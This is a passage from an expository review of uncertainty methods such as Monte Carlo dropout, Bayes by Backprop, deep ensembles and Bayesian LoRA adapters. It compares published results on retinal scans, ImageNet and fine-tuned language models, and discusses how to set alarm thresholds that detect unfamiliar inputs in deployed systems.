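The spread shrinks for the same reason as in the linear classifier with the score w × x. An absurd value moves the sampled raw scores further apart, but if they all have the same sign, the logistic function turns them into nearly identical probabilities.

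A numerical prediction, such as a GDP nowcast, does not pass through a function that flattens out in this way, which may be why extreme inputs widened the spread of the nowcasts in 2020 but narrowed it here. An alarm for a classifier could use the spread of the raw scores instead of the probabilities, though that would not help detect patients who are unusual in subtler ways.

Bayes by Backprop was one of the few exceptions in this test, perhaps because its sampled networks gave scores with different signs. Larger scores then push some probabilities towards 0 and others towards 1, which increases the spread. The signs differ when the networks' weights vary widely. Ulmer and colleagues think this variation came from underfitting, meaning that the method had not learned the task well. If so, a user would have to choose between a network that predicts deaths well and one that detects absurd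 records.

### Retinal scans from another country

Photographs of the retina can reveal diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks on 35,126 scans from the United States to recognise sight-threatening cases. They then tested the networks on 2,929 noisier scans from India, taken with different equipment.

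The test imitates a clinic in which the network refers its most uncertain cases to a specialist and diagnoses the rest itself. If the uncertainty is informative, the remaining diagnoses should become more reliable as the network refers more cases. The mean-field method in this study closely resembles Bayes by Backprop. The main difference is that its prior is always centred on the learned means, so the KL term affects only the standard deviations. Each sampling method used five passes, and the ensemble had three networks.

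The middle columns of the table give the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones after none, half or 70% of the scans are referred. The last column gives the AUROC for telling Indian scans from American ones by their entropy.

| Method | Diagnosis, American scans (0 / 50 / 70% referred) | Diagnosis, Indian scans (0 / 50 / 70% referred) | Detection of Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 / 0.911 / 0.949 | 0.922 / 0.801 / 0.554 | 0.376 |
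| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 / 0.953 / 0.974 | 0.940 / 0.874 / 0.653 | 0.376 |
| Mean-field method | 0.833 / 0.855 / 0.882 | 0.914 / 0.938 / 0.930 | 0.512 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 / 0.917 / 0.950 | 0.942 / 0.912 / 0.674 | 0.417 |

On American scans, dropout was the best single-network method at every level of referral. On Indian scans, its AUROC before any referral was even higher, but referring the least certain scans made the remaining diagnoses worse. A clinic that checked only the AUROC before referral would have missed this problem. Among the 30% of Indian scans on which the dropout network was most certain, about 12% of its diagnoses were wrong, compared with 2% for American scans.

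Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referral by uncertainty was no better than referral at random. The results look slightly better when measured by accuracy. Dropout was right on 86.8% of all the Indian scans and on 88.2% of those left after 70% were referred, while random referral would have left accuracy unchanged. That gain of 1.4 percentage points is tiny for a procedure that sends most patients to a specialist.

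The mean-field method was the exception. As more patients were referred, its accuracy on the Indian scans rose from 84.1% to 92.7%, and its AUROC rose at first and then fell slightly. Band and colleagues attribute the fall to the network having to refer patients for whom its predictions were both confident and correct. This method had the lowest AUROC on American scans of the four methods in the table, and its calibration error on Indian scans was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for dropout. A clinic that chose between the two by performance on American scans, or by calibration on Indian scans, would have preferred dropout, although dropout's uncertainty was much less useful for choosing which Indian patients to refer.

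Neither method worked as an alarm for the change of country. The mean-field method performed close to chance. Dropout was worse, because its predictions tended to have lower entropy on the unfamiliar scans than on the familiar ones. If the clinic had set a threshold on American scans, it would therefore probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian patients than of the American ones, even though the network made more mistakes on the Indian scans.

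In another test, the networks were trained only on eyes with no, mild or moderate disease and then tested on severe cases. Dropout's detection AUROC was 0.349, even worse than for the change of country, but referral greatly improved its results. It recognised 86.4% of the severe cases as sight-threatening, and 99.5% of those left after it had referred half. The mean-field method went from 71.5% to 86.7%. Severe disease presumably looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so most cases were unfamiliar but easy, and the mistakes were among the few that looked doubtful. The low detection score would therefore have been misleading for a clinic that wants to catch errors.

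These results depend on how the settings are chosen. Band and colleagues chose the settings again using 733 more Indian scans, without training any network on those scans, and both accuracy and referrals on Indian scans improved markedly. This is useful when a clinic can collect a few cases from the new population in advance, but it does not help with an unexpected shift.

### ImageNet in 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduce *probly*, a Python package for uncertainty methods, and use it to compare more than twenty of them. They fine-tuned a pre-trained 50-layer network for ImageNet and trained an 18-layer network from scratch for CIFAR-10. Unlike the 2019 benchmark, the study reports the AUROC for detection. For the sampled methods and the deep ensemble, the score is mutual information, which isolates the disagreement among their predictions. An ordinary network makes only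 one prediction, so its score has to come from that.

The study divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones. For ImageNet, the near images show objects from new classes, many chosen because they are easy to confuse with the training classes. The far images are photographs of plants and animals, and close-ups of textures.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
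|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

Neither dropout nor Bayes by Backprop clearly beat an ordinary network on any of the four tests. On ImageNet, dropout differed from the ordinary network by about as much as results varied between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods were worse than the ordinary network. This agrees with Raina and Schmah's finding for disagreement under Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10.

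At an AUROC of 0.78, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images catches only about 29% of unfamiliar ones, compared with about 36% at the ensemble's AUROC of 0.82. A user who needs to catch most unfamiliar images would have to accept many false alarms with any method in the table.

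Hofman and colleagues also measured how well each method's uncertainty scores identify its errors on familiar ImageNet photographs. They had the network reject its most uncertain cases and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Bayes by Backprop scored 0.930, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.927, while dropout scored 0.921 and the deep ensemble 0.935. Temperature scaling scored only 0.914, even though it improved the detection of unfamiliar images. It does not change the predicted classes, so its lower score presumably comes from a change in how it ranks images by uncertainty. Evidently, a change in ranking that helps detect unfamiliar images can make mistakes on familiar ones harder to find.

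### How the score measures disagreement

How well the sampled networks detect unfamiliar inputs depends on how one measures their disagreement. Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests with a measure that is zero whenever all the sampled networks choose the same class, however much their probabilities differ. Dropout's AUROC for near images on CIFAR-10 then fell from 0.838 to 0.608, because sampled networks usually agree on the class whether or not the image is familiar. A user who counts how often the sampled networks choose different classes would therefore lose most of the signal.

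The credal wrapper can also improve on mutual information. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability given by any of the ten networks in the ensemble. Its score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within these ranges. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 for near images and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far ones. Both scores used the same trained networks, so the whole gain came from how the wrapper combines their predictions.

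Hofman and colleagues trained ten networks with Bayes by Backprop, each with a different prior width, and used the range of the ten averaged predictions as the uncertainty score. On ImageNet the AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.800 for near images and from 0.778 to 0.823 for far ones. This fits the earlier finding that the prior largely determines the uncertainty away from the data, since networks with different priors should differ most there. But ten separately trained networks also form a kind of ensemble, so the different priors may explain only part of the improvement.

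The disagreement did less well at choosing which examples to label, a task on which it had led to poor choices in Foong and colleagues' experiments. On the 2026 study's dataset of measurements from images of capital letters, dropout and Bayes by Backprop reached average accuracies of 0.962 and 0.955 with examples chosen by disagreement, compared with 0.934 for an ordinary network given random examples. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, they reached only 0.655 and 0.316, compared with 0.875 for the ordinary network. Adding aleatoric uncertainty to the score raised their accuracies on the synthetic dataset to 0.822 and 0.435, still below the ordinary network's. The comparison also reflects how well each method learns from few examples, so bad choices may not explain the whole gap.

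### Which of the 2019 findings still hold

The advantage of deep ensembles has held up best. They had the highest AUROC in three of the four columns of the 2026 table, and Hofman and colleagues recommend them to users who need one method for several tasks. The advantage is not a rule, however, because on the retinal scans the ensemble's referrals failed almost as badly as dropout's.

In 2019 tests, dropout was better calibrated than temperature scaling on corrupted photographs, but in 2026 temperature scaling detected foreign images better in all four tests, with a fraction of the computation. The results are compatible because corrupted and foreign images are different kinds of shift, and calibration and detection are different qualities of the score.

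Bayes by Backprop is now practical on ImageNet, at least when starting from a pre-trained network. But its lead on shifted digits has not carried over to photographs, which confirms Ovadia and colleagues' warning that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on other datasets.

Premise 4 is therefore not true in general. Where the two methods separated unfamiliar inputs well, as on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network usually did so at least as well. Dropout also failed in the cases where ordinary networks failed, such as most patient groups and the Indian scans. Bayes by Backprop and its mean-field relative sometimes did better in those cases, but their networks were less accurate on familiar data.

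## Tests on large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, compared with tens of millions at most for the image classifiers in the 2026 benchmark, so users rarely apply Monte Carlo dropout or Bayes by Backprop to the whole network. Almost all the tests concern a small trainable part that users add to the model.

### Adapters instead of whole models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text (pretraining) and often continue on a smaller, specialised dataset (fine-tuning). Applying Bayes by Backprop to every weight of a model with 7 billion weights would mean learning 14 billion numbers. Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters, but it assumes the network was trained with dropout, and few users have the resources to retrain every weight. Deep ensembles require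 several copies of the model, and Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that in many settings even five copies of a large model do not fit in memory.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this problem. It keeps the original weight matrix W₀ of a layer fixed and trains two thin matrices, together called an adapter, whose product is added to it:

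W = W₀ + B × A

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix W₀ has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, meaning A has eight rows and B has eight columns, the adapter has only 65,536. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random inputs only to the adapter, both during fine-tuning and at prediction time.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) adapted Bayes by Backprop to large language models in *BLoB*, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation.

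1. Keep W₀ fixed and set B to zero, so that the model starts out unchanged.
2. Give each entry of A a mean and a standard deviation. For each batch of training questions, draw a random value for every entry.
3. Run the model with W₀ + B × A and compute the usual cost, with the KL term applied to A only.
4. Adjust B, the means and the standard deviations by backpropagation.
5. To answer a new question, draw A ten times, run the model each time and average the ten sets of answer probabilities.

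BLoB uses standard deviations for A but not for B, because random values in both matrices made early training unstable. It therefore adds only 32,768 parameters to the adapter in the example. Weights of the full layer that depend on the same entries of A vary together, as in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, even though the entries of A are independent.

### The BLoB comparison

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in elementary science. They then tested it on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, as a small shift from the training data, and on college chemistry and physics questions as a large one. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, both in per cent.

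| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.5 / 12.6 | 66.2 / 22.2 | 75.1 / 16.5 | 40.6 / 21.7 | 28.8 / 29.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.7 / 13.1–14.5 | 69.0 / 19.5 | 76.0 / 15.3 | 42.7 / 17.9 | 29.2 / 29.5 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 81.4 / 13.3–15.3 | 67.3 / 7.6 | 75.2 / 6.4 | 43.8 / 12.0 | 30.6 / 17.5 |
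| Bayes by Backprop | 82.1 / 11.4 | 67.3 / 19.9 | 75.8 / 13.4 | 42.4 / 15.7 | 30.2 / 26.1 |
| BLoB | 81.5 / 3.8 | 67.7 / 9.6 | 76.4 / 5.5 | 44.8 / 9.8 | 31.6 / 18.3 |

(Two entries are ranges because the published tables disagree.)

Dropout was hardly better calibrated than plain fine-tuning. Standard Bayes by Backprop, applied to A alone, did somewhat better here but was unreliable elsewhere. On a small set of two-option fill-in-the-blank questions, its accuracy was 56.5%, against 69.0% for plain fine-tuning. BLoB had much lower calibration errors than either, so its changes to the algorithm mattered. They include a different formula for the standard deviations, separate noise for each question in a batch, and a reweighted KL term. Under shift, though, an ensemble of three ordinary adapters was about as well calibrated as BLoB.

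### Newer models and methods

Several successors cut the number of extra parameters. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a finished adapter and search for the largest amount of random variation they can add while keeping its performance acceptable. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ScalaBL, which learns a distribution over only as many numbers per layer as the adapter's rank, adding about 1,000 parameters in total. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), presents DALorRA, a method closer to dropout. It splits the adapter into as many parts as its rank, gives each part an on/off switch and learns the probability that the switch is on, much as Concrete dropout learns its rate.

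*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on the Qwen3 family of models. The next table shows its results for Qwen3-14B and those of Zhang and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B, with both models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The figures are calibration errors in per cent on familiar questions and on college chemistry and physics questions. The two groups used different versions of the college questions, so the columns are not directly comparable.

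| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.8 / 32.5 / 38.4 | 4.6 / 24.4 / 27.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8 / 30.9 / 33.1 | 4.1 / 23.2 / 26.2 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8.2 / 18.9 / 26.8 | 2.3 / 16.4 / 18.2 |
| BLoB | 3.4 / 14.8 / 12.3 | 2.5 / 22.5 / 21.9 |
| DALorRA | 3.1 / 14.6 / 15.5 | not tested |
| ScalaBL | not tested | 1.8 / 14.1 / 19.7 |
| Temperature scaling | not tested | 3.1 / 13.7 / 13.8 |

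Dropout again made little difference. BLoB's large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B mostly disappeared on Qwen3-14B, where temperature scaling was better calibrated on both college subjects. Temperature scaling's calibration error averaged 10.9% over five college subjects, compared with 17.1% for BLoB and 20.2% for dropout. Dropout beat temperature scaling on corrupted photographs but not on these questions.

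Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report calibration errors that were at best 84% lower for another adapter method, on models with up to 30 billion weights. Dropout and BLoB both require access to a model's weights, so someone who can reach the model only through its developer's interface can't use them.

### Calibration is not an alarm

These tables allow a rough estimate of how far average confidence falls on unfamiliar questions, but they don't show whether the sampled adapters disagree more on them. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, the confidence of Llama2-7B with plain fine-tuning fell 36 points, from 94% on elementary science to 58% on college physics. With BLoB, it fell 35 points, from 85% to 50%. BLoB was much better calibrated, but an alarm triggered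 by low confidence would have received about the same average signal from either method.

The estimated falls in average confidence are smaller on newer models. On Llama-3.1-8B they are 17 points for plain fine-tuning and 32 for BLoB, and on Qwen3-14B they are 5 and 9 points. This is partly because Qwen3-14B answers two thirds of the physics questions correctly, so its confidence should fall less. But it gets a third of them wrong with an average confidence of about 94% after plain fine-tuning. Average confidence also doesn't show how much the scores for the two groups of questions overlap, so it can't be used to work out the AUROC.

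Samplawski and colleagues came closer to testing an alarm. They added heavy noise to medical scans and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also accepts images, yes-or-no questions about them. On the questions it got wrong, the entropy of its answers was much higher with BLoB than with plain fine-tuning, and temperature scaling again did about as well as BLoB. The researchers did not compare noisy scans with clean ones, so a method that was less certain about everything would also have scored well.

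An active learning test did use disagreement itself. The model had to match a plotted curve to its formula, and each method repeatedly chose ten more examples to label. The sampling methods chose by mutual information, which measures disagreement, and ended with better log-likelihoods than plain fine-tuning, which chose by entropy. BLoB did about as well as dropout, although it was better calibrated. This is modest evidence that adapter disagreement is informative, but the methods may also differ in how well they learn from few examples.

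### What makes adapters disagree

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, derive how much random adapters change a model's output before fine-tuning. If the entries of both A and B come from a normal prior with standard deviation σ, and the rank is r, then for small changes

variance of the output at x ≈ r × σ⁴ × |g(x)|²

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's weights, so its length |g(x)| measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in those weights. The formula does not include the input's distance from the training data.

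As in the earlier linear classifier, a probability p varies less the closer it is to 0 or 1, because its gradient contains the factor p × (1 − p). If two prompts have equally sensitive raw scores, the spread is about 25 times smaller for one answered with 99% confidence than for one answered with 50%, whether or not either is familiar. Before fine-tuning, the spread therefore mostly follows the pretrained model's confidence. Fine-tuning then narrows the distribution in the directions that the training questions constrain, which could restore some contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

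Kuśmierczyk and colleagues use the formula to choose the prior from the fine-tuning data before training begins. This takes less computation than trying many priors, but like cross-validation, it relies on familiar examples.

### Detecting unfamiliar prompts and wrong answers

A few studies do report an AUROC. The most favourable result comes from *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024), which describes fine-tuning Llama 3 on textbook material and then testing it on statements in English and in Samoan, a very obvious shift. The AUROC for recognising the Samoan statements ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 across the methods and scores compared. Epistemic uncertainty separated the languages more clearly than total uncertainty did when the method was a relative of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that ran several training processes in parallel, but samples taken one after another from a single process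 gave no such improvement.

Subtler shifts gave worse results. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024), an ensemble of adapters trained on common-sense questions was more uncertain on questions from MMLU, a large collection of academic tests, but the uncertainty scores for the two groups overlapped considerably. The adapters in a second ensemble, trained on MMLU's science and technology questions, disagreed more on new questions of that kind than on other datasets, so the ensemble's AUROC was below 0.5. Science questions are probably harder, which may explain the disagreement.

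For many users, wrong answers matter more than unfamiliar prompts. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate model fine-tuned to estimate whether another model's answer is correct. This model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.859, and running it five times with dropout did not change that figure. The paper suggests that low-rank changes provide too little randomness. This is plausible because, at rank 8, the random changes can move a layer's output in only eight of its 4,096 directions.

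*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested dropout on DeBERTa, a smaller language model used to recognise made-up statements. Averaging predictions over 20 passes raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, but AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978. This is weak evidence for or against dropout as an alarm, because there was little room for improvement and the score was the average of the predictions rather than their spread across passes.

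### What counts as unfamiliar

In all these tests, "unfamiliar" means different from the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data are vast and usually undisclosed, and may well contain college physics or even the test questions. Samplawski and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the model could answer nearly as many questions before fine-tuning as after. Because such questions are not really new to the model, a narrow spread on them does not mean that the alarm failed.

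Adapter methods treat the original weights as exactly known and put a distribution only on the adapter's weights. If the pretraining data contained little about a rare disease, the original weights may be badly wrong on that subject, but the spread of the predictions does not reflect uncertainty about them.

Researchers can get closer to unfamiliar prompts by generating new material or waiting for it to appear. Samplawski and colleagues generated their curve-matching questions from random formulas, and fine-tuning raised accuracy on them from 67% to 97%. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that their models had seen the text in training. But a new web page can be about a familiar subject, so new text is not necessarily the kind of unfamiliar input an alarm should detect,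 and the user of a closed model cannot check whether it is.

### Spread over free text

With multiple-choice questions, a program can read the probability of each answer letter and compare it across sampled adapters. Free text has no fixed list of answers, so semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy. For example, a model might answer a question about the capital of France five times, with "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". Counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five answers. Grouping them by meaning puts four together and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

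Semantic entropy is usually computed from repeated answers by one model with fixed weights. The answers can differ because language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so semantic entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A model asked to name a prime number below 20 may give eight different correct answers without lacking any knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that measures based only on the output do not fully capture epistemic uncertainty after fine-tuning on little data. Isolating epistemic uncertainty would require comparing how the answers vary between adapters with how they vary within each one.

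Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler measure on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They drew several adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, had each generate an answer, and counted how many answers matched, ignoring minor differences in formatting. This is reasonable for answers of a few words but would fail on paragraphs. The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.819 with BLoB and 0.821 with DALorRA, a difference well within the variation between runs. The comparison did not include repeated answers from an ordinary adapter, so it is unclear how much the random weights contributed.

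*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) tests a variant of Monte Carlo dropout. It switches off neurons in one of three layers, in steps of five up to 30, and uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether the answer still means the same as the original. With a model specialised in mental health, the method recognised questions about eye medicine as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.93. With a model specialised in eye medicine, the AUROC for mental-health text was 0.82. These are among the best results for any form of dropout on language models, but the subjects are so different that a simple list of keywords might also have separated them.

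### Do larger models disagree less?

If epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models grow, an alarm based on it may weaken with each new generation. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports such a collapse in small, simple networks, where measured epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks became more complex. Gal's thesis describes the opposite for larger networks, and the 2024 study does not establish what causes the collapse.

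*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers an explanation. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of several networks, the members disagree less, because averages vary less than single networks do. With ten independent networks per member, the variance between members falls to a tenth. A very wide network may behave like such an average. In the experiments, the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs also fell as the members grew. Since a uniform reduction in disagreement would not change the AUROC, disagreement must have shrunk by different proportions on different inputs.

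In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) respond to the claim that large datasets make Bayesian methods unnecessary. In their tests on images and language, uncertainty on both familiar and unfamiliar data followed predictable curves as datasets and models grew. The datasets were typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured disagreement between models of similar size, most of which had separate training runs. To avoid the problem of different wordings, they gave every model the same passages and compared the probabilities for the next token. They divide the avoidable part of a model's average loss in two:

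avoidable loss = loss removed by pooling the models + avoidable loss that remains after pooling

The first part is visible as disagreement. The second consists of errors that the models share, which no measure of disagreement can reveal.

Across the public model families, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part of the avoidable loss, which disagreement reveals, by about 24 to 37%. The invisible part, which comes from shared errors, fell by about 42 to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks with size but reveals a growing share of the remaining avoidable loss. For example, suppose the visible part is 0.02 and the invisible part is 0.08, so that disagreement reveals 20% of the avoidable loss. At the rates measured for the Pythia family, a model ten times larger would have a visible part of 0.013 and an invisible part of 0.042, and the visible share would be 23%.

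Two further findings support using disagreement as an alarm. Disagreement was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, written music and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text, at all four model sizes tested. It also shrank more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict than for easy ones. Both findings compare averages, so it remains unknown how much the levels of disagreement on familiar and specialised text overlap.

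Adapters cannot produce much of this disagreement, however. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that shared the early part of their training disagreed less the longer they had shared it. They conclude that ensembles of adapters are much less diverse than separately trained models. The same reasoning applies to dropout and BLoB, whose samples all start from one pretrained model. If that model learned a mistake in pretraining and fine-tuning did not correct it, every sampled adapter is likely to repeat it, and the spread of their predictions will be narrow.

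## Setting an alarm threshold for a deployed system

Even if the spread separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, someone still has to decide how wide it must be to raise an alarm. Premise 5 is that a threshold fixed before deployment keeps working afterward. Such a threshold can control the false alarm rate only while the distribution of familiar inputs stays the same.

### From held-out inputs to a threshold

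The user sets aside familiar inputs that played no part in training, computes the spread for each, and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, gives an exact rule. For n held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest spread, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 950. If new familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the spread of a new input is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the 950th smallest held-out spread 5% of the time.

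A low target for the false-alarm rate requires many held-out inputs. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest spread among them. Because the threshold then depends on a single input, there is about a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.3%. Nowcasting models have too little data for such low targets. Németh and Hadházi hold out eight quarters, so with one nowcast per quarter the lowest possible target is one in nine, or 11%.

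*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a general safety margin for the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out inputs, one can be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 4.3 percentage points above the target. The paper adds that controlling false alarms does not limit the share of bad cases the detector misses. The threshold is set using only familiar inputs, so it does not show how wide the spread will be on unfamiliar ones.

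The threshold also depends on the number of passes. With ten passes, chance makes the measured spread vary by about 24%, compared with 7% for 100 passes. A user who sets the threshold with 100 passes and then runs only ten in deployment to save time will get a different false-alarm rate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, advise using exactly the same settings when setting the threshold and when running the deployed system.

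### When the familiar inputs change

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested fixed thresholds in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 19.4% on test data that were still supposed to be familiar, because the variation in the test data differed slightly from that in the training data. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns of the same problem in inspection robots, whose surroundings, operators and hardware all change after the threshold is set.

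The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold on recent inputs. But nobody has checked which of those are familiar, and Balachandran proves that this limits any method. Suppose more inputs than before have a wide spread. Either the familiar inputs have drifted, or unfamiliar inputs that look like the most unusual familiar ones have arrived. Both explanations can produce exactly the same stream, so a method has to treat them alike. If it keeps false alarms at rate α under the first explanation, the share of unfamiliar inputs it can catch under the second is at most

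α / (π + α × (1 − π))

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. With α = 5% and π = 0.1%, the ceiling is 98%, which hardly matters. With π = 10%, it is 34%. This is a worst case, because many unfamiliar inputs look nothing like familiar ones.

Resetting the threshold can still be worthwhile. Balachandran proposes a cautious method that kept false alarms below the 10% target in all 1,695 tested cases with drift, and caught about two thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set with perfect knowledge. Detectors that learn freely from their own decisions did much worse. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the examples these detectors had stored as "unfamiliar" were familiar, and their AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Premise 5 therefore fails if nobody maintains the threshold, but it can hold if people regularly confirm a sample of recent inputs as familiar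 and recompute the threshold from them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unfamiliar. The alarm catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar inputs. That gives 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. At one minute each, checking a day's flagged inputs would take about 106 people working eight-hour days.

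The table shows how this changes with the share of unfamiliar inputs, the false-alarm rate and the share caught.

| Unfamiliar inputs | False-alarm rate | Share caught | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 67.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 58% | 579 | 999 | 36.7% |
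| 0.1% | 5% | 29% | 290 | 49,950 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 23 | 999 | 2.2% |

The second row is too optimistic for a user who only raises the threshold, because a higher threshold also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. If the spreads for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, catching 95% of unfamiliar inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires an AUROC of 0.99. Raising the threshold on the same score to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers the share of unfamiliar inputs caught to 58%, as in the fourth row.

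The last two rows use an AUROC of 0.78, about what dropout and Bayes by Backprop reached on ImageNet's far images. At this AUROC, a stricter threshold makes the alarm almost useless, because it catches only 23 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and still only one alarm in 45 is correct.

False alarms are a minor problem for some users. An economist who makes twelve nowcasts a year at a false-alarm rate of 5% would get a false alarm about every 20 months. False alarms also matter little if the response is automatic, such as running a slower model on the flagged input.

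### Single inputs or a window

A user can also test whether the average spread over many recent inputs has changed, since averaging removes much of the variation between individual inputs. Model C in the earlier example had an AUROC of only 0.64 because its spread was 0.2 higher on unfamiliar inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average over 100 independent inputs has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the same difference equals five standard deviations. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch more than 99.9% of 100-input windows in which every input is unfamiliar.

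The advantage disappears when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If they make up 10% of the window, the average moves by only 0.02, and the window needs 10,000 inputs for that shift to equal five standard deviations. A system with a million inputs a day collects those in about 15 minutes. If unfamiliar inputs make up 0.1%, the window needs 100 million inputs, or 100 days, and ordinary changes in the familiar inputs would have hidden the difference long before then. A window test therefore suits a change that affects a large part of the stream, such as a hospital's new scanner, but cannot identify a single unusual patient.

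### Dropout uncertainty in a drift detector

Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) built such a test from Monte Carlo dropout in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*. For each new input, they ran 50 passes in a classifier or 100 in a regression network, then fed the entropy of the averaged prediction or the variance of the predictions, respectively, to ADWIN, a standard drift detector. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits it into two parts with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports a drift and drops the older part. The system then requests the true outcomes for the latest 1% of the stream and retrains the network on these and the original data.

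The researchers first used two synthetic datasets in which they knew when each drift occurred. Dropout detected every harmful drift with no false alarms, after an average of 133 inputs on one dataset and 247 on the other. A statistical test on each input variable was faster, at 66 and 50 inputs, but raised 17 and 11 false alarms. It also responded to changes that didn't affect the outcome, which dropout did not flag. This is an advantage of the spread over input checks, because a network can learn to disregard irrelevant variables. However, Baier and colleagues created the drifts by changing the distribution of the inputs, so these experiments do not cover cases where premise 1 fails. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in the outcomes alone, and assume that such changes are uncommon.

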